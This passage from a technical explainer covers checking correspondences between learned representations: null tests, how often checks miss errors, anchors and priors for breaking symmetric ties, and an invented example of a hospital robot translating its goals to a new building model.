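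A strength near the null value doesn't rule out a correspondence. In simulations with few known nodes, the solver needed a correlation above the phantom level to find the true matching. Below that threshold, it returned a phantom matching even though the correct one was stronger.

### Where the random-network test breaks down

Fishkind and colleagues state their conjecture for networks with at least about 300 nodes and a density between 0.05 and 0.95. Each pair of nodes may have its own probability of a link, but all these probabilities must come from the same distribution.

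Real networks don't meet this assumption exactly, but the results were still informative. One test compared the links among 1,382 English Wikipedia articles with the links among their French counterparts. As more known articles were added, the share of correct matches grew, and so did the gap between the real strength and the phantom level. The researchers also matched the electrical connections among 279 neurons in a roundworm to the chemical ones. Even with 200 neurons known, the match was poor and the gap stayed small.

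Block structure causes more trouble because it can raise the correlation measure without distinguishing nodes in the same block. In one experiment, a fifth of the nodes formed one block and the rest formed another. The correlation measure was about 0.23 before the researchers added any correlation between individual links, well above the 0.12 at which failed matches levelled off. But all the nodes in the smaller block had the same probabilities of being linked to other nodes, so the true matching of these nodes fit no better than any other, apart from noise.

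Stronger blocks can make the test fail completely. Suppose 1,000 nodes form two equal groups, with a density of 0.8 within groups and 0.2 between them. A matching that gets the groups right but shuffles the nodes within them disagrees on about 32% of pairs, compared with 50% for an average matching. Its strength is $1 - 0.32/0.5 = 0.36$, three times the phantom level, although almost every individual match is wrong. A matching that swaps the two groups has the same strength.

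Fishkind and colleagues suggest generating null networks with the same blocks and the same densities between them. A score above those of the null networks shows only that at least part of the match is correct. The test also requires knowing the blocks, and representations often contain clusters that nobody has labelled.

### Null tests for vectors and paired data

With paired data, a null test can shuffle the pairs. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) does this for measures of similarity between networks. It calculates the score for the true pairing and for $K$ random pairings. If $m$ of the random scores are at least as high as the true one, the p-value is $(m+1)/(K+1)$. The test assumes that every pairing would be equally likely if there were no real relationship.

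The correction can be large. Gröger and colleagues prove that for two unrelated representations of $n$ items, with $d_X$ and $d_Y$ uncorrelated dimensions of unit variance, the squared entries of the cross-covariance matrix add up to $d_X d_Y/(n-1)$ on average. With 1,000 items and 768 normally distributed dimensions on each side, the unrelated representations would score about 0.43 on linear CKA, a common similarity measure where identical representations score 1.

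Choosing the best of many comparisons inflates the score further. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the highest score. Gröger and colleagues therefore repeat the whole selection for each random pairing. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) uses the same procedure and applies each shuffle to all the layers at once. Researchers who select among several solvers, distances or subsets of items should repeat those choices for each random pairing too.

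Shuffling the items is useless as a null test for unpaired alignment because the solver already searches over their order. A shuffled copy is the same problem with the same best objective value. The null data must break the structure that shuffling preserves, for example by replacing one representation with random vectors that have the same covariance.

None of these null tests can detect a tie, because a mirrored translation with the same objective value as the correct one beats random data by the same margin.

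### Measuring how often the checks miss an error

A check's miss rate is the share of wrong translations that it passes. To measure it, researchers need translations they already know to be right or wrong, without giving the check that information. They can get these by withholding a captioned dataset's true pairs. They can also create each kind of error deliberately, which keeps one common kind from dominating the average.

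| Error | How to create a case with a known answer | Check most likely to miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Objective mismatch | Distort one model until the true matching no longer fits best | Restarts |
| Systematic distortion | Make a different item stand out on each side of a symmetric set | Resampling |
| Shared mistake | Build several translators from one wrong map | Agreement |
| Choice made by a penalty | Make two features identical in the fitting data only | Bootstrap with a fixed penalty |
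| Unreached rival | Use a problem with a known better solution that the solver rarely finds | Restarts |
| Missing counterpart | Remove one category from one side | Any check that assumes a full matching |

The chance that a passing translation is wrong depends on how many of the candidates were wrong, as well as on the check's miss rate. Yin and colleagues' agreement threshold missed 16 failures. These were 13% of all failures but 31% of the 52 translators that passed, because most of the candidates were failures. If only one translator in ten were wrong, about 1.5% of those that passed the same check would be wrong.

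Even the 13% is probably optimistic, because Yin and colleagues chose the threshold using the same 161 translators. A fair test would set the threshold on some encoders and count misses on others. The test should also be large, because a check that catches all of 20 independent known failures could still have a true miss rate of up to about 14%.

The rate can change when the data change. Jiang and colleagues tested pretrained classifiers on photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. Disagreement between two runs was usually close to their error rate, even on a new style. The exceptions were classifiers trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, and classifiers trained on sketches and tested on photographs. Someone without labels in the new style couldn't have identified these exceptions.

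The error limit that defines a failure may also need to change with the dataset. Yin and colleagues applied their translators to 85,782 web images with short, noisy captions. The error exceeded 5% for 57 of 68 pooled translators, but also for 19 of 68 maps fitted with true pairs. The 5% limit had marked clear failures on the original photographs, but it was too strict for these captions.

Translations of values are harder to check because there is usually no set of true pairs to hold out. A miss rate measured on colours or captions applies to a goal only if errors in translating the goal affect the checks in the same way. Average accuracy can't show this, since a goal may depend on a few states that the test items barely cover.

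In a simulation, the designer knows the reward and can count how often a translation passes every check but still leads the agent to the wrong place. That rate applies only to goals about as simple as the simulated ones. In other cases, there may be no correct answer. If a new model divides an old category in two, and people disagree about which half the goal was meant to cover, nobody can say whether a check has missed an error.

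## What to do after a warning: anchors, new probes or no translation

When several translations fit equally well and the goal depends on which one is right, choosing between them requires information beyond the data already fitted. This can be a few known pairs (anchors), a better choice of items, or an assumption about what the right translation looks like. Anchors are the safest of these and are sometimes easy to get. If both models accept the same inputs, running one input through both gives an anchor. For a vision model and a language model, captioning one image gives an anchor.

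### How many anchors a symmetric set needs

An anchor is an item whose correct match is known, so it rules out every translation that sends that item anywhere else. On the ring of nine evenly spaced hues, 18 translations fit equally well. Anchoring red leaves two: the correct one and its reflection across the line through red. That reflection moves every other hue, so anchoring any second hue rules it out.

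On a ring of twelve, the reflection that leaves red in place also leaves the opposite hue in place, so an anchor there adds nothing. *On The Fixed Number of Graphs* (2015) defines two relevant numbers. The fixing number is the fewest items that remove every symmetry if we choose them well, and the fixed number is the fewest that are sure to do so whichever items we choose. Both are 2 for the ring of nine. For the ring of twelve, the fixing number is still 2, but the fixed number is 3.

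*Fixing Numbers of Graphs and Groups* (2018) suggests picking items with large orbits. An item's orbit is the set of places the symmetries can send it, and anchoring the item divides the number of tied translations by the size of that orbit. For the nine hues, anchoring red reduces the 18 tied translations to 18/9 = 2. Every other hue then has an orbit of two, so a second anchor leaves 2/2 = 1 translation.

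Near-ties don't have exact orbits, but we can look for an item that the candidate translations send to very different places. In the grey-scale example, black is a good choice because two of the four near-optimal matchings send it to white. The first mid grey is a bad choice because matchings A and D both match it to itself, even though D sends black to white.

Keeping at least one anchor out of the fit is useful for checking the translation. A mistaken anchor on the ring leads to a wrong translation that still fits perfectly, and only another known pair can reveal the error.

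### Anchors in many dimensions

An orthogonal map can need far more anchors. With $k$ linearly independent anchors, the remaining $d-k$ dimensions can still be rotated or reflected, which leaves $(d-k)(d-k-1)/2$ free angles, as with too few pairs in a Procrustes fit. In three dimensions, two anchors leave one possible reflection, and a third removes it. In 768 dimensions, determining the map from anchors alone would take 768 anchors.

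In practice a translation usually needs fewer anchors, because the unpaired items also constrain it and most of them vary mainly in a limited number of directions. *Representation Alignment from a Few Paired Data via Distilled Optimal Transport* (Kordes and Dorent, 2026) uses 100 to 500 anchors and describes each item by its similarities to all of them. Both models share the anchors, so these lists of similarities are directly comparable, and a smoothed transport plan can match them. An item that the anchors cover poorly gets a blurred row in the plan, which is a useful warning about that item. With only one anchor on the nine-hue ring, for example, the anchor's two neighbours would have identical lists.

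Other results also suggest that a few known pairs can be enough. In *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026), matching whole distributions and adding known partners for 1% of items worked as well as pairing every item, or better, though 1% of a large training set can still be a lot of pairs. *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026) fitted orthogonal maps to paired images from a few classes, and adding more classes soon made little difference. Both models in that paper had learned from images and text together, so they probably had more in common than two unrelated models.

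The number of anchors needed also depends on the models. For one pair of encoders, Yin and colleagues found that their pooled method without anchors did as well as an orthogonal fit to 200 to 500 anchors. For a harder pair of encoders, fitting the two separately with 1,000 anchors gave an error of 2.3%, slightly worse than the 2.0% from pooling without anchors.

### When one anchor is enough

Shrestha, Timilsina and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment*, prove that a single known pair can be enough to determine a translation, however many dimensions there are. Their method looks for the invertible function $g$ that minimises

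$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert J_g(x) \rVert_0$$

while sending the anchor to its partner and making the translated items, as a collection, match the real items on the other side. $J_g(x)$ is the Jacobian, a table of how strongly each output coordinate responds to each input coordinate at $x$. The double bars with a subscript 0 count its non-zero entries, so the method prefers translations in which each output depends on few inputs.

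By the theorem, the result equals the true translation almost everywhere, with probability one, under these assumptions:

- The true translation is a smooth, invertible function with no noise.
- For every input coordinate, there is a group of output coordinates that all depend on it and have no other input in common.
- The Jacobian varies enough from point to point to rule out certain degenerate cases.
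- The anchor is an exact pair, drawn at random from the data.

The proof first uses an earlier result that any $g$ at least as sparse as the truth can differ from it only by reordering the input coordinates and reshaping each one separately. Matching the distributions then leaves at most two smooth ways to reshape each coordinate, one increasing and one decreasing. With $D$ coordinates, there are at most $2^D \times D!$ candidates, which is a very large but finite number. Each wrong candidate agrees with the truth only on a set of points with zero probability, so a random anchor rules them all out.

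In two dimensions there are at most eight candidates. If the points are spread evenly over a square with sides of length 1, the candidates differ by the square's eight symmetries. They send an anchor at (0.3, 0.8) to eight different places, so its partner identifies the right candidate. An anchor at (0.5, 0.8) would leave two candidates, because reversing the first coordinate doesn't move it, but a randomly drawn anchor has zero probability of landing exactly on the line where the first coordinate is 0.5.

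This is why the earlier counts don't apply. Every hue on the ring lies on the axis of some reflection, so one anchor always leaves a rival translation. For orthogonal maps in three or more dimensions, infinitely many rotations leave any given anchor in place. The sparsity assumption excludes those rotations even without an anchor, because they mix coordinates.

The theorem may be of little use for two ordinary networks. If their neurons are related by a general rotation, every output depends on every input, so the second assumption fails. Shrestha and colleagues suggest that other structural conditions could replace sparsity, but leave this to future work.

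Their experiments show that the anchor and the sparsity penalty have to work together. The task was to translate handwritten digits into digits rotated by 90 degrees, using one randomly chosen pair:

| Training objective | Average error |
|---|---|
| Matching distributions only | 0.50 |
| With the sparsity penalty | 0.63 |
| With one anchor | 0.65 |
| With both | 0.20 |

A method that knew the label of every digit had an error of 0.35. In a separate test with shorter training, five different anchors gave an average error of 0.37 with a standard deviation of 0.09, so the choice of anchor mattered somewhat.

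A harder task, turning outlines into rotated photographs of shoes, needed more anchors. The perceptual error was 0.40 with one anchor, 0.38 with five and 0.32 with ten. StarGAN-v2, an existing method for unpaired images, scored 0.39, so a single anchor gave no advantage over it. Shrestha and colleagues attribute the need for more anchors to imperfect optimisation and to real images only roughly meeting the assumptions. The theorem also assumes unlimited unpaired data and doesn't cover anchors with errors.

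### Choosing new probes

Sometimes an anchor would assume the very thing being studied. A researcher who asks whether two people's colour experiences correspond, for example, can't start by assuming that red matches red. The alternative is to change the probes, the items both systems respond to, so that the set is no longer symmetric.

Xu and Kanan tested this on the 93 representations from 12 vision models in which the nine-hue ring had often failed. They compared the ring with three other sets of nine colours: a random draw from the full range of colours, the set with the highest catastrophic cost they could find, and the set that best distinguished three theories of how colours are arranged. They chose the last two sets using only those theories, not the models' representations. They then split the units of each representation in half and aligned the halves, as before.

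| | Evenly spaced hues | Set with high catastrophic cost |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic failures | 75.3% | 2.2% |
| Exact recovery | 8.6% | 52.7% |
| Average displacement | 0.415 | 0.034 |

The models, layers, solver and number of colours were the same in both columns. The new colours fixed 68 representations and broke none.

The random draw still failed in 15.1% of representations, so avoiding an exact symmetry wasn't enough. The set that best distinguished the colour theories did slightly worse, although its catastrophic cost was higher. A set that is good for comparing theories isn't necessarily good for finding a correspondence.

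Small irregularities may not help either. Xu and Kanan varied the spacing of the twelve gratings, whose alignment had failed catastrophically in 51.6% of representations. Slightly jittering the orientations raised the catastrophic cost in 92 of the 93 representations, but it fixed only 16 alignments and broke 12, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Making the spacing clearly uneven reduced the failure rate to 19.4%.

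For colours, varying saturation and brightness was the most effective change. With hues still evenly spaced, it raised the catastrophic cost of a nine-colour set from 0 to about 0.2. In simulations, sets of 18 to 24 colours already gave most of the benefit.

These experiments aligned two halves of the same network, so aligning two different models would probably fail more often. For other kinds of data, Xu and Kanan suggest adding inputs that separate the features in question, but they haven't tested this. For example, if every dog in a collection stands on grass, the obvious additions are dogs indoors and empty lawns.

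### Priors that break ties

A prior is an assumption, added to the objective, that favours some translations over others. Suppose it adds a penalty $R(\pi)$ to the objective of matching $\pi$, and an automorphism $\sigma$ makes $\pi$ and $\pi \circ \sigma$ tie. The tie survives exactly when

$$R(\pi \circ \sigma) = R(\pi)$$

so a prior with the same symmetry as the data can't help, however heavily we weight it.

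Demetci, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Isometric Ties and Introducing Priors in Gromov-Wasserstein Distances*, add the items' raw features to the objective. Their augmented Gromov-Wasserstein method looks for a plan $P$ between items and a second plan $F$ between features that together minimise

$$\alpha \sum_{i,j,k,l} \left(D^X_{ik} - D^Y_{jl}\right)^2 P_{ij}P_{kl} + (1-\alpha)\sum_{i,j,a,b} \left(X_{ia} - Y_{jb}\right)^2 P_{ij}F_{ab}$$

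The first sum is the ordinary Gromov-Wasserstein objective. The second is small when matched items have similar values on matched features, where $X_{ia}$ is the value of feature $a$ for item $i$. Rotating all the items preserves their distances but usually changes their feature values, so the second sum breaks many ties.

Using features doesn't break all the ties. Take nine fully saturated hues, evenly spaced from pure red, and suppose that distance depends only on the angle between hues. The features are the amounts of red, green and blue light. A third of a turn sends red to green, green to blue and blue to red, and reordering the three features exactly undoes this. Six of the 18 symmetries amount to reordering the features, so six translations still tie. They stop tying if we specify which feature is which.

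Knowing some matches in advance can help a lot. Demetci and colleagues matched brain cells from mice and bearded lizards, which share many related genes. Without any known gene matches, their method paired 67% of the cell types correctly. With 20% of the gene matches it reached 83%, and with 60% it reached 100%. In their experiment with handwritten digits, however, they chose the method's settings by how many digits it matched correctly. Someone without the correct matches couldn't have done this, and a different $\alpha$ might favour a different translation.

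Ren, Poulenard and colleagues (2018), in *Continuous and Orientation-preserving Correspondences via Functional Maps*, use a different prior to stop maps between 3D bodies from swapping left and right. At each point on a body, they take two directions along the surface and check whether the turn from one to the other is clockwise or anticlockwise, as seen from outside. A mirrored map reverses the turn, so they add a penalty for reversals. Changing one minus sign in the penalty to a plus produces the mirrored map instead, so the prior works only because we know that the correct map isn't a mirror image. With the penalty alone, the maps still mixed up some limbs, and a later refinement step improved these matches. Learned representations usually have no inside or outside, so this prior has no obvious equivalent for them.

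A prior can also break a tie without giving any evidence about which translation is right, as picking the first candidate alphabetically would. Preferring translations that change their inputs very little is just as arbitrary when the two coordinate systems are unrelated, as in the example that turned hot into cold. A useful prior relies on a checkable fact about the items, such as which genes are related. Reporting the objective with and without the prior shows that the translations were tied before the prior was added.

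### When no remedy is available

A translation fitted on other data may still work. When Yin and colleagues tried to fit new maps on two smaller image-caption collections, their pooled method failed on both, with average errors of 36% and 31% on the original photographs. They then reused the link between the image and text spaces from the original collection and refitted only the maps within each kind of data. Those errors fell to 1.5% and 1.4%, and errors on the new collections' own pairs stayed below 5%. This approach requires running all the original encoders on the new data, and any mistake in the old link carries over.

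Otherwise, the agent can keep one translation from each cluster, go ahead where they agree closely enough, and ask a person about the rest.

Telling apart the 18 translations of the hue ring takes at least five yes-or-no questions, because four can distinguish at most 16 candidates. Asking "which of these nine is red?" instead leaves only two candidates, and one more question leaves one. People can't judge activation vectors, so the question should show them the images, places or sentences that produce each state. The question can also be about the goal, such as "is this the room you want?" The answers should include "none of these", because all the candidates may be wrong.

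People make mistakes too. If each person is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote of three people is wrong 2.8% of the time. But if the question itself is confusing, they may all make the same mistake, and asking more people won't help much.

If nobody can answer, or if the fit is no better than one between unrelated data, it is better not to translate. An agent may still be able to pursue its goal by running its old model alongside the new one and using the old model to evaluate states. This works only while the old model can interpret the sensors, and the evaluations won't benefit from anything the new model has learned.

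### A report on an invented case

A hospital delivery robot is replacing its model of the building, whose east and west wings are nearly mirror images. Both models contain the same 40 locations and the travel times between them, but nothing shows which location in the old model corresponds to which in the new one. The robot's goals are defined in the old model.

| Entry | Result |
|---|---|
| Goals | Deliver to the pharmacy, in the east wing. Return to the charger, in the central lobby. |
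| Objective | Average squared mismatch in travel times. The best value found is 9.1 (in seconds squared). |
| Tolerance | 1.5, half the width of the 95% interval for the difference between the two best translations, from 1,000 resamples. |
| Checks run | Symmetry test: reversing east and west changes the travel times by only 2%. Restarts: 200, from random one-to-one matchings. Four ended in solutions that no other run found. |
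| Clusters found | Two. Upright: 70 runs, best objective 9.1. Mirrored: 61 runs, best objective 9.6. The displacement is at least 0.48 between clusters and at most 0.03 within them. |
| Value differences | Pharmacy: 1, on a scale from 0 to 1. The mirrored translation sends the robot to the linen store. Charger: 0. |
| Null test | 99 random layouts of the same size, with 200 restarts each. The lowest objective is 310, so p = 0.01. |
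| Not tested | Errors that affect all the travel times in one model. |
| Decision | Use the translation for charging, but not for deliveries. Ask a porter to identify the pharmacy in the new model. The lobby would be a useless anchor, because both translations agree on it. |
| After the anchor | The porter's answer rules out the mirrored cluster. A second known location, the laundry in the west wing, confirms this. Allow deliveries, and repeat the value comparison for any new goal. |
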